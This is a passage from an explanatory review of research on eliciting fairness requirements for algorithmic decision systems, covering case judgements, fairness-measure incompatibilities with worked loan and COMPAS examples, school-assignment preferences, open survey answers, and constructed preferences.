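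Cheng and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, later interviewed 12 parents and social workers about child abuse predictions. The participants judged 14 prepared pairs of cases and answered questions about rules, and many gave consistent reasons in the two tasks. One gave priority to the younger child in a pair, and later cited that choice when rejecting demographic parity across ages. Another chose the child favoured by two features over the child favoured by one. The interviewers had asked participants to think aloud, which may have made them more consistent, and 12 people are too few to show how common it is for people to be able to explain their judgments. But the interviews count against a strong version of the view, in which people cannot put their reasons into words at all.

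Judging cases can also be hard. *Effort-aware Fairness*, a 2025 study of lay people, uses comparisons of individuals to reduce the influence of mathematical ability and mental effort. But the people Cheng and colleagues interviewed struggled to compare pairs that differed in several features, especially when these pointed in different directions. Some filled gaps in the records by imagining what might have happened in the family. One called a prediction unfair because it seemed wrong for a single child, without comparing that child with anyone. Jung and colleagues offer four answers, none of which can record such a complaint.

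### Learning what counts as similar

Other researchers use case judgements for a narrower purpose, to learn which people are similar. They fit a formula for the distance between two people, such as

distance = √(sum over features of weight × difference²).

A large weight on previous offences makes two people with different records count as less alike. The software adjusts the weights until people whom participants judged similar are close together and others are far apart. This makes explicit the part that Blake left out, although a researcher chose the form of the equation.

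Early work of this kind assumed that people could judge similarity more easily than they could define it. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) assumes that experts can say who is equally deserving much more easily than they can measure how similar two people are, and treats their answers as subjective and noisy. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) shows how to approximate a similarity measure by asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions. It assumes that the arbiter knows the field well and has no explicit biases, which is a strong assumption to make about an end-user.

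A common rule for software that detects abusive comments is that replacing one group's name with another's should not change the decision. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* that such a rule can treat complaints that a film is "so old" and "so gay" as equivalent, although only the second is abusive. They generated pairs of comments that mentioned different groups and asked crowdworkers whether both comments deserved the same treatment. The workers agreed that they did for more than 75% of the pairs. The researchers then trained a model to predict such judgements for new pairs, and used its predictions to train fairer software. The study shows that people's judgements of cases can correct a rule written by researchers, but the workers might also have been able to state a better rule themselves, since many people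 could explain that "gay" is being used as an insult.

Results for decisions about people are more modest. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 Americans who had served on juries to rate how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend. The researchers fitted similarity measures using 140 of the defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned measures were clearly better than an unweighted distance at ordering defendants by how close their ratings were, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves.

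The former jurors were also answering questions about risk and bail. The researchers assumed that a sense of fairness lay behind the answers, but the bail decisions give some reason to doubt this. People can agree on how risky defendants are and still disagree about what should happen to them. Of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, the most lenient juror would have granted bail to 76.5% and the strictest to none.

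In the most recent study, *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) also asked people for the tolerance, which Jung and colleagues left to the engineer. Ten annotators first judged whether pairs of COMPAS defendants were similar, using 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white ones. They agreed moderately, scoring 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah fitted a distance formula to the majority's answers. Another 60 people, half Black and half white, then each looked at 200 pairs that were similar according to the formula and said whether the gap between the two defendants' risk scores was acceptable.

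The typical Black respondent was equally likely to accept or reject a gap of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the typical white respondent, that gap was 0.063. The evidence that the two groups really differ is weak. Both figures are about as strict as the tolerances people stated directly to Luo, Nakao and colleagues, although those were for other measures. When Shah trained a model to these tolerances instead of a looser tolerance of 0.10, violations fell from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%.

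However, an engineer can satisfy these tolerances without changing how anyone is treated. Shah moved every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, so two defendants who had scored 0.7 and 0.4 now scored 0.52 and 0.49. The violations disappeared, but everyone stayed on the same side of the 0.5 cutoff, so no decision changed. The scores also became less informative about who would reoffend. Someone who had called the original gap unfair would have little reason to be satisfied, since one defendant would still be labelled high risk and the other would not.

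## The view that people want several things that cannot be had together

A loan applicant might understand every fairness measure, be able to say what they want, and still give an engineer a set of requirements that no system can meet. Suppose the applicant wants the bank to approve both groups at the same rate, to make mistakes about each group equally often, and to ensure that approved borrowers in both groups are equally likely to repay. Each could be a testable requirement, but all three concern the same applicants, so meeting one limits how far the bank can meet the others. On this view, users have difficulty because they ask for too much, and careful people may do worst because they list more of what they care about.

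Long lists are easy to collect. In the matching study by Luo, Nakao and colleagues, participants made about five matches each.

### What equal approval rates would cost

In the loan example, the bank can equalise approval rates by approving 62 people in group B instead of 41. Only 30 people in group B would repay, so at least 32 of those approved would not. The share of non-repayers who are approved rises from 20% to at least 46% (32 of 70) in group B, but stays at 20% in group A. The share of approved borrowers who repay falls from 66% to at most 48% (30 of 62) in group B, compared with 87% in group A. The applicant gets demographic parity but loses predictive equality, and the decisions are further from predictive parity.

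The bank could instead approve only 41 people in group A. This would break equal opportunity, because the bank would have to refuse at least 19 of the 60 good borrowers in that group, or 32%, while refusing 10% of those in group B.

Some pairs of wishes can be satisfied together, but with drawbacks. The bank can satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity if it approves 27 good borrowers in group B, as it does now, and 35 bad ones. Half the bad borrowers in group B would then get loans they cannot repay, which may do them more harm than good.

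The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds follows a simple formula. If a system approves a share t of good borrowers and a share f of bad borrowers in both groups, then

gap in approval rates = difference in base rates × (t − f).

Here the gap is 0.30 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.21, or the 21 points in the table. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, in which case good and bad borrowers have the same chance of a loan. Better prediction widens the gap. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would approve 60 people in group A and 30 in group B.

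### An equation behind the COMPAS dispute

Predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the two with an equation that holds for any group and any system that sorts people into two classes:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the loan example, FPR is the share of bad borrowers whom the bank approves, p is the base rate, PPV is the share of approved people who would repay, and FNR is the share of good borrowers whom the bank refuses. For group B, the equation gives

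30/70 × 14/27 × 27/30 = 14/70 = 0.20,

which matches the table. The 27s and the 30s cancel, so the equation depends on no assumption about lending or about how the system works.

Suppose the applicant insists on both predictive parity and equal opportunity. Group B must then have group A's ratio of bad to good approvals, 8/54, and the bank must still approve 90% of group B's good borrowers. The equation gives 30/70 × 8/54 × 0.90 = 0.057, so the bank can approve only 4 of the 70 bad borrowers in group B (6%), while it approves 8 of 40 in group A (20%). This violates predictive equality. The gap in approvals also grows, because the bank now approves only 31 people in group B. The bank cannot restore predictive equality by approving more bad borrowers in group B, because at a rate of 20% it would approve 14 of them and would need to approve about 95 good borrowers to keep the ratio, but group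 B has only 30.

This is why both sides in the COMPAS dispute could be right. There, the "positive" label is high risk, p is the share of defendants who reoffend, and predictive parity means that defendants labelled high risk reoffend equally often in each group. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. If PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica had found that it was nearly twice as high. The imbalance persisted at a higher cutoff for "high risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

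### Risk scores and the two exceptions

The problem also arises in the many systems that produce a probability instead of a yes or no, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that among people in each group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% repay. The second is that borrowers who repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that borrowers who default do too. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

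The loan example shows why. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of good borrowers and x that of bad borrowers, the same in both groups. Then

group A: 0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6

group B: 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3.

The first equation gives x = 1.5(1 − y), and the second gives x = 0.43(1 − y). Both hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, so other solutions exist. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, but a lender could not use those scores to choose between applicants.

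The proof applies however the probabilities are produced, so a panel of loan officers who assigned them by hand would face the same limits. Users may have good reasons to ask for a human decision-maker, but having one would not remove this conflict.

### What people wanted from a hiring system

Conflicts between definitions of fairness matter for elicitation only if people want the definitions that conflict. In *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, Burda and van Otterloo (2026) surveyed 51 people about a hiring scenario. So that respondents didn't have to learn formulas, the survey gave them 12 plain statements to accept or reject, which the researchers mapped to six definitions of fairness: demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality, predictive parity, fairness through unawareness and individual fairness. Respondents broadly supported leaving out sensitive attributes and equalising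 error rates, but they were divided over demographic parity when base rates differ.

Other studies of hiring fit this pattern. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) found that people consider hiring algorithms most procedurally fair when sensitive attributes are not used. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) examined a random sample of 100 longer comments by people who had acted as employers in an online experiment. About 12% said they had actively tried to select men and women equally, while 35% preferred to treat similar candidates alike without considering gender.

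Burda and van Otterloo use an illustrative dataset to show that favoured measures can conflict. Their procedure maps respondents' preferences to measures, makes the trade-offs explicit, and produces a recommended set of requirements for the hiring system. Someone still has to decide which favoured measure takes priority, and counting who agrees with each statement cannot settle that.

Even the two most popular wishes in the survey can conflict. In a variation on the loan example, good borrowers in group B tend to have shorter credit histories and so get lower scores. A bank that ignores group membership and uses one cutoff for everyone might approve 54 of the 60 good borrowers in group A (90%), but only 18 of the 30 in group B (60%). The bank could equalise these rates by lowering the cutoff for group B, but then its system would need data on who belongs to group B.

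An engineer might reconcile fairness through unawareness with equal error rates by using group membership only while training the model. The engineer would choose weights on the other features that bring the groups' error rates together, then withhold the attribute when the system judges applicants. This meets the definition of fairness through unawareness, usually with some loss of accuracy. Whether it satisfies the respondents depends on what they meant by leaving the attribute out. If they meant that an employer should never record gender, the employer could not check whether the error rates are equal.

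The survey is weaker evidence about individuals than about the sample. If 60% of respondents support each of two conflicting rules, as few as 20% may support both, and the rest of the conflict is between people. The division over demographic parity is plainly a disagreement between people. Respondents can also agree with one statement without giving up another, so the survey can show which wishes are popular but not which ones people would sacrifice.

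### One person with several priorities

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model conflict within one person. The person has several priorities, each of which ranks all possible decision rules from best to worst. If a runaway trolley must hit one of two groups, for example, someone might want to save as many people as possible, save family members, and avoid harming protected groups disproportionately. Each priority has a weight, but the person treats all of them as authoritative and may be unable to trade one off against another. Pairwise comparisons that force the person to choose between two decisions in a case can then fail in two ways.

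The first failure occurs because some priorities are about the whole pattern of decisions. In an example adapted from theirs, a lender has two loans to make, and for each must choose between an applicant from group A and one from group B. A participant wants group A to get 55% of the loans and group B 45%. We can score each outcome by adding the squared distances from these targets, so a lower score is better.

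| Who gets the two loans | Distance from the targets |
|---|---|
| One from each group | 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 |
| Both from group A | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |
| Both from group B | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The participant wants one loan to go to each group, but the researcher asks only who should get the first loan. Giving it to group A improves the score by 0.600 if the second loan goes to group B, while giving it to group B improves the score by 0.400 if the second goes to group A. A participant who does not know where the second loan will go, and weighs the two possibilities equally, will answer "group A", and will say the same when asked about the second loan. Software that treats these answers as a general preference for group A will give it both loans.

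If the participant wants an exactly even split, the two possibilities cancel out, so that priority has no effect on the answers and a weaker one decides them. Flanigan and Si describe a person who cares mostly about sharing two goods equally between two people, and slightly about favouring a relative. If the weights are 90% and 10%, a rule that shares the goods scores 0.95 by the person's own priorities, and a rule that gives both to the relative scores 0.10. The software detects only the preference for the relative, so it chooses the second rule. Flanigan and Si prove that no amount of data from such questions can reveal the weight on the missing priority.

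Some people seem to judge fairness across many decisions. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, some participants acting as employers knowingly applied their own notions of fairness beyond a single hiring task. If people judge this way, their choices between two applicants may not reveal whether they want demographic parity or equal opportunity, since both are properties of many decisions together. Inconsistent answers may also come from a coherent wish that the question gives people no way to express. The obvious remedy is to show people two whole systems and ask which is fairer.

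The second failure remains even then. Take the system in the loan table and the rival that approves 50 people from each group. The gap in approval rates is 21 points for the original and zero for the rival. The gap in false approvals is zero for the original and 28 points for the rival, which approves 2 of 40 bad borrowers in group A and 23 of 70 in group B. Suppose an applicant puts 60% of the weight on equal approval rates and 40% on equal false approvals. The evidence on each side is

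for the rival: 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.126

for the original: 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112.

A standard model keeps only the difference, 0.014, and treats the applicant as mildly preferring the rival. Flanigan and Si keep the two totals separate. In their model, a person can decide only if one side's lead is a large enough fraction of all the evidence, say a quarter. Here the lead is 6% of the evidence, so the applicant is in conflict. If both gaps had been tiny, there would have been little evidence on either side and the applicant would have been indifferent. A researcher who forces an answer cannot distinguish conflict or indifference from a real preference.

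To see how often people's wants conflict, researchers examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. One participant, weighing a patient with a dependant against one who would live longer, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so in at least two of the three choices. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are also common in ordinary speech, so the figure of 18 probably overstates how many people were torn.

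### What an "undecided" answer adds

In this model, a researcher can learn more from "undecided" than from a choice. If the applicant in the last example chooses the rival, the researcher learns only that equal approval rates carry more than 57% of the weight. If the applicant says "undecided", and the required lead is a quarter, the weight must be between 44% and 69%, which rules out strong views in both directions.

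Flanigan and Si tested the idea on simulated people who chose among candidates with five features. When forced to answer, these people resolved their indecision by tossing a coin, following their most important priority, or favouring the candidate most like themselves. The software's estimates of their weights were then off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were still good on average, losing 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake, but in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39%.

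In a second simulation, the simulated people could report indecision. At a middling level of indecision, 25 questions were enough to bring the error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people were forced to answer, even though they behaved exactly as the software assumed, and 0.34 when the questions they could not answer were thrown away. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no difference, so one "undecided" button would be enough.

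The gains may be smaller with real people. The simulated people reported indecision accurately, whereas a tired participant might press the button to avoid thinking. The software also picked the most informative question each time and knew all five priorities in advance. When indecision was most widespread, the idealised forced answers did better. The button also doesn't help with priorities that depend on other cases. For these, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and then using comparisons to find the weights. They have not tested this with participants, and someone would have to translate the words into formulas.

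### How much the conflict explains

The results above concern exact equality, so tolerating small gaps removes some of the conflict. If a bank approves 90% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in both groups, and the base rates differ by 5 points instead of 30, approval rates differ by 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5 points. A user who accepts gaps of up to five points can have both demographic parity and equalized odds.

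Allowing a difference of five percentage points between groups may resolve one conflict between fairness requirements but not another. Suppose a risk tool labels 65% of reoffenders and 35% of other defendants high risk, whatever their race. If the groups have the base rates of reoffending in the Broward County data, the tool labels about 50% of Black defendants and 47% of white defendants high risk. Among those labelled high risk, 66% of Black defendants reoffend, compared with 54% of white defendants. The tool therefore meets the requirements for equal error rates and equal labelling within five points, but not predictive parity. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for their three conditions, showing that a system can come close to meeting all of them only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

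Incompatibility is therefore a good explanation of why an engineer cannot build everything on a user's list, but a poorer one of why the user cannot shorten the list. People looking for a large, cheap flat in the city centre cannot have all three either, but most can say what they would give up. If people were equally clear about fairness, an interviewer could resolve the conflict with one more question. The view also requires that people hold fairness priorities they cannot trade off, and the evidence for this comes mostly from a model and interviews about kidneys.

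People may also struggle to rank measures because they don't know what a gap would do to anyone. Chouldechova works this out for a simple sentencing policy, in which defendants labelled high risk get the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. The expected difference in sentence between people in two groups who do not reoffend is

(maximum − minimum) × gap in false-positive rates.

With sentences of one and five years and a gap of 20 points, people in the worse-treated group serve an extra 0.8 years on average, although none of them would have reoffended. If the court used the same scores to offer support to high-risk defendants, the same gap would give that group more help. Users who don't know how the label will be used have little basis for ranking the measures, even if their values are clear.

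## The view that the options offered leave out what people mean by fair

Even people with clear priorities can choose only from the options researchers offer them. Suppose a researcher shows a loan applicant the system in the loan table and the rival that approves 50 people from each group, and asks which is fairer. The applicant picks the original. She may think it is fair, or she may think both are unfair because neither lets a refused person explain a missed payment, and pick the one she minds less. The researcher records the same answer either way. On this view, users struggle to state fairness requirements because the procedures for collecting them give users no way to say what they want to say.

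Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, make this argument about systems that collect people's preferences and combine them into a decision. Part of the problem is mathematical, because a ranking records only order. A parent who would be content with any of three schools, and would score them 9, 8 and 7 out of 10, submits the same list as a parent who would be content with none of them and would score them 3, 2 and 1.

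### Ranking schools in San Francisco

The evidence comes from San Francisco's public schools, where the district introduced an assignment algorithm in 2011. Families ranked as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked, and the algorithm placed children as high on their lists as it could. When a school had too few places, children in priority categories, such as younger siblings of current pupils, were admitted first, and a lottery settled ties. The district hoped for more equal access to good schools and more diverse classrooms. Instead, segregation increased, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

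Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and analysed the district's documents to find out why. Most families want a good school close to home, but parents can rank only the schools that exist. A lack of school bus routes put distant schools out of reach for parents without a car or the time to travel. The African American Parent Advisory Council objected that children had to leave their communities to get a good education. It asked the district to create strong programmes in poorer neighbourhoods and to protect local children's access to them. Parents cannot express these concerns by ranking 72 schools.

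The district did try to help through the algorithm by giving priority to students from the neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice. Many of them still enrolled in under-served schools, because they could not or did not want to attend the popular ones. The schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. An official who checked only how well the algorithm satisfied students' preferences would have missed the problem.

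The case shows that officials can satisfy people's recorded preferences without giving them what they need. It is an imperfect analogy for fairness requirements, though, because the parents were ranking schools for their own children rather than rules for treating everyone, and the algorithm did not predict anything about them. It therefore doesn't show that people would find every fairness measure unacceptable.

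Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can work when participants have roughly equal power and resources. Some evidence for this comes from *WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019), in which participants built models for distributing donations and felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. This counts against the claim that structured questions always miss what people mean, although confidence was a poor guide to understanding in the comprehension tests.

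A simple fix is to let people answer "none of these is acceptable". The two parents would then give different answers, but the district would still not know what would satisfy the second parent. Robertson and Salehi suggest asking families to weight factors such as distance and language programmes, or to give their views on the order of the priority categories. Someone must still decide which factors to list, so Robertson and Salehi also want communities to deliberate about the list.

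Longer lists also have drawbacks. In *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, Robertson, Albiston and colleagues (2023) drew on 27 interviews with parents and the people who help them enrol in two school districts. They argue that a format structured enough for large numbers of people cannot cover every need. Putting a vague need into the format also takes time and effort, so parents with fewer resources find it harder to convey what they want.

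People seem willing to accept some extra effort to express their preferences. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), an experiment on voting formats for public budgets, participants tried six formats and recommended those that let them express their preferences well. How easy they found a format had almost no effect on whether they recommended it. But these formats only let people say more about the listed options, so the result does not show that people were dissatisfied with the list.

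### What people say in their own words

Researchers can find out what lists of measures leave out by asking people about fairness without offering definitions. Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, analysed answers from the German Internet Panel, a survey that recruits a representative sample of the population aged 16 to 75. In July 2021, 4,090 people read short descriptions of computer programs for decisions in banking, hiring, criminal justice and unemployment services. The descriptions varied in whether the decision would help or punish someone, whether the program also used data from the internet, and how much say a human had.

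Each survey respondent rated four descriptions for fairness and explained the first rating in their own words. The survey deliberately did not define fairness. In one description, a program compares a job applicant's CV and online information with those of current employees and recommends whether to hire the applicant. Someone in human resources then decides.

Half of the 3,697 people who wrote a meaningful explanation used 12 words or fewer. The researchers developed 23 codes while reading the answers and gave each answer up to five. They could not code 293 answers, which were off topic or too vague. The other 3,404 received 4,366 codes in total, grouped into four themes.

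| Theme | Codes assigned | Most common point |
|---|---|---|
| Human elements in decision-making | 1,886 (43%) | Each person is unique, so comparing people is wrong (745) |
| Shortcomings of the data | 1,088 (25%) | Data cannot capture a whole life (600) |
| Social impact of AI | 704 (16%) | Using personal data without consent violates privacy (222) |
| Properties of AI | 688 (16%) | Programs are useful assistants if humans stay in control (404) |

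Few people raised the concerns behind demographic parity or equalized odds. The closest code, that a program may shut some people out of jobs or credit, accounts for 134 assignments (3.1%). The code for bias inherited from historical data accounts for 11 (0.3%).

Many more answers concerned procedural fairness, which is fairness in how a decision is made rather than in who gets what. Respondents wanted a human to decide, a conversation with the person affected, more than one decision-maker, some control for the person affected, or a decision they could understand. Together these five codes account for 1,056 assignments, or 24%.

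Complaints about data often led to similar requests. One respondent pointed out that a gap in someone's employment could be due to three years of cancer or parental leave. To treat that applicant fairly, the employer would have to ask about the gap, whereas an engineer could equalise hiring rates between groups without anyone asking about it.

The survey's wording probably explains part of this pattern. It asked how fair it was "to make a decision in this way", which invites answers about process. The descriptions covered the program, its data and the human's role, but not how often different groups succeeded. The answers also varied with what the descriptions emphasised. More people wanted a human decider when the program decided alone, and more complained about privacy and distorted data when the program used the internet.

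Other studies that Szafran and Bach review suggest that people mention outcomes more often when they are asked a different question. Juijn and colleagues gave people a definition of fairness before asking about recruitment algorithms, and the 225 answers mostly concerned outcomes and process. Van Nuenen and colleagues asked 663 people from disadvantaged or marginalised backgrounds how automated systems had treated them unfairly. One of the most prominent complaints was that a system had denied them resources such as jobs. The German answers are therefore good evidence that people count process as part of fairness, but they only weakly suggest that people do not care about equal outcomes.

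Open answers also conflict. Szafran and Bach assigned 169 codes to the view that programs are objective, mostly in answers that rated a program as fair, and 96 to the worry that human decision-makers are prejudiced. But they assigned 513 to the view that a human should decide. Asking people to use their own words reveals more of what they want, but an engineer would still have to choose between the conflicting views.

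### A study that let people define their own measures

The matching study by Luo and colleagues gave people more freedom than most studies of fairness measures. The researchers recruited 30 people from ten countries, aged 21 to 76, though 19 were aged 20 to 30. All but one had a university degree, and 14 had applied for a loan. An earlier study by the same group had people negotiate over measures, but here each participant worked one-on-one with a researcher and thought aloud.

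After ranking features and matching them to measures, participants could change their ranking in a final task. When someone described a measure of their own, the researcher wrote it down. The software showed participants the applicants' records and how the model weighted each feature. It also explained every measure with a plain description, a chart and pictures of the people counted.

Specialists who use the German credit records usually check for bias by age, gender and foreign-worker status. The researchers analysed answers from 26 people, who each selected about six of the 20 available features on average. Together, they selected every feature except the amount of credit requested. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. But 15 people selected whether the applicant had a registered telephone, 12 selected the number of dependants,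 and 10 selected the purpose of the loan.

Participants' reasons for selecting features had little to do with the law. Sixteen said a feature they had selected was irrelevant to repaying a loan. One called the telephone entry "nonsense". Eight objected to a model prejudging people's choices, such as what they wanted the money for. A form that listed only protected attributes would have missed these concerns, so this finding is the study's clearest support for this view.

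The 128 matches were spread over many measures.

| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| Participant's own measure | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Predictive equality or predictive parity | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Of the 26 participants, 20 used different measures for different features, whereas specialists often apply the same measure to every attribute. One person chose consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign worker status, conditional statistical parity for gender, and a measure of their own for the purpose of the loan. A survey that allowed only one favourite measure would have missed most of this person's answer.

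Participants were about as strict on other common pairings as they were on age and foreign-worker status. The average tolerance was 4.75% for counterfactual fairness on the telephone entry and 3.5% for conditional statistical parity on dependants. Individual answers varied widely. The 3.5% is the average of only three answers, two of 5% and one of 0.5%. One participant set 0.5% for all six of their features, while another accepted 20%. In the final task, ten people changed their priorities, usually by moving a single feature, which may mean their preferences were unsettled.

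### The answers that did not fit

Even in this study, Luo and colleagues excluded the data of four of the 30 participants because their answers concerned what the model should use, not whether its outcomes were fair. These four thought a fair system should base its decisions on whether the applicant could afford the loan. They selected features such as the credit amount, existing credits and the state of the applicant's bank account, and disregarded gender. Two of them stressed that everyone should go through the same assessment.

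For the same reason, the analysis excluded part of the answers of three other participants, who wanted to keep features such as gender and telephone out of the model. This approach, called fairness through unawareness, was not among the eight measures. In total, seven of the 30 participants said something about fairness that the analysis left out.

The researchers report these exclusions and had a reason for them, since a tolerance for unequal outcomes makes little sense for a list of permitted inputs. Some of the four may also have misread the task, taking features "crucial for assessing AI fairness" to mean the features a bank should consider. But with these participants excluded, the counts cover only people who were willing to define fairness by outcomes.

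Some included answers also differed little from excluded ones. Eight participants said they wanted to remove the influence of irrelevant features, a common reason for choosing counterfactual fairness. A model that doesn't use a feature passes the counterfactual test for that feature. So if one participant says that gender should make no difference and another says that the model should not use gender, an engineer could satisfy both by removing gender from the model. Yet the researchers would count the first answer as a choice of counterfactual fairness and exclude the second. Some of the 31 choices of counterfactual fairness may therefore have been requests about process, which participants expressed through the closest option offered.

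### Whether the self-made measures were new

Participants defined their own measures in 28 of the 128 matches (22%), which suggests that the list of eight was too short. But all 28 were combinations of existing measures, and only ten people made them. Two of those people account for nearly half, since one used the same combination of three measures for eight features and the other used the same pair for five.

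Five of the 28 combined equal opportunity with an equal "true negative rate", meaning that the bank refuses bad borrowers at the same rate in each group. An equal true negative rate is equivalent to predictive equality, so the combination is equalized odds, which was already on the list. If participants could have ticked more than one measure for each feature, the eight listed measures would have covered all 28.

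Some people may have combined measures because they found it hard to choose. Nine participants said that understanding the measures took considerable time and effort. One of those who combined consistency with counterfactual fairness wrongly believed that satisfying one would also satisfy the other. A model with a strict cutoff that ignores gender passes the counterfactual test for gender, but it can still approve one of two nearly identical applicants and refuse the other. On the other hand, participants designed their measures while studying eight ready-made ones, so they may have been less inventive than they would have been without examples.

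Combinations can also be hard to build. Several participants wanted both equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness for gender, among other features. In the earlier bank example, if women are the group whose good borrowers have shorter credit histories, a single cutoff might approve 90% of good male borrowers and 60% of good female borrowers. A lower cutoff for women would close the gap, but changing the gender entry would then change the decision for anyone who scores between the two cutoffs, say 20% of applicants.

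| | Gap in approval of good borrowers | Decisions that change with gender |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 30 points | 0% |
| Lower cutoff for women | 0 points | 20% |

Luo and colleagues list three ways to combine measures, and here they give different results. If the system must satisfy both measures within a tolerance of 5%, neither version is acceptable. If the engineer averages the two figures with equal weights, the lower cutoff is better, with an average of 10 compared with 15. If one measure takes priority, the better version depends on which measure that is. Reweighting the other features might satisfy both measures, with some loss of accuracy.

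Participants set one tolerance for each combination and did not specify which of these methods they wanted. The software could not calculate the self-made measures, so participants never saw how the model performed on them. A self-made measure may be closer to what a person means by fair, but an engineer may have to guess more to apply it than to apply a measure from the list.

### Turning requests about process into requirements

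Requests about process can be precise enough to test. A bank could require that nobody be refused without a conversation with a loan officer, that two people approve every refusal, or that the model ignore records more than five years old. An auditor could check all of these from the bank's files, so they are easier to verify than equal opportunity. They don't specify a group, a measure and a tolerance, so a form built around those three parts would exclude them even though an engineer could implement them.

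However, a fair process may still need an outcome test. Suppose the system in the loan example approves 90% of good borrowers in each group, refusing six in group A and three in group B. The bank agrees that an officer will interview everyone the system refuses. The officer interviews all nine but recognises only the six in group A as good borrowers. The bank has kept its promise, but it now approves 100% of good borrowers in group A and still only 90% in group B. An auditor who checked only that the interviews took place would miss this difference.

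A process that people ask for does not necessarily make decisions seem fairer to them. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 267 people judged a fictional loan approval process. Explanations and the chance to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, but there was no evidence that human oversight did. In the German survey, by contrast, the wish for a human decider was one of the most common codes, while only 25 code assignments concerned a lack of transparency. The two studies asked different questions of different people, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it gives designers a reason to test whether a requested process meets the concern behind the request.

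The most common answer in the German survey was that each person is unique and nobody should be judged by how other people have behaved. This answer is also the hardest to turn into a requirement, because any lending system that learns from past borrowers judges people this way. Consistency would not answer the objection, since it requires the system to treat people as comparable. An engineer could satisfy these respondents only by not building the system, and a researcher who asks them which fairness measure the system should meet has already assumed that the bank will use it.

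## The view that people have no settled preference before they are asked

On this view, many people have no requirement in mind before they are asked, so longer lists and open questions don't help them. They work out what they want while answering, using whatever the question draws to their attention. If one bank asked applicants to set a tolerance and another asked them to choose between two systems, the same people could give the banks conflicting requirements, and they would have no earlier opinion to judge which was right.

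Psychologists call preferences that people form only when asked "constructed preferences". Slovic writes in a 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, that preferences are often formed this way, especially when a decision is important, complex and unfamiliar. A fairness requirement is all three, and few loan applicants, for example, have ever had to decide how large a gap in approval rates is acceptable. A later book by Lichtenstein and Slovic, also called *The Construction of Preference*, suggests only that people must "sometimes" construct their preferences on the spot.

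### Choosing, pricing and filling in a number

The main evidence comes from asking people for the same preference in two ways. In one experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered two bets to people in a Las Vegas casino.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average:

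11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9

2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9.

People chose the two bets about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, and 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the long shot. Someone with a settled preference should ask more for the bet they prefer. Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, but pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose.

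Two economists listed 13 possible flaws in the research on preference reversals and still found reversals after controlling for them. Others eventually eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who state fairness requirements seldom encounter any of these conditions.

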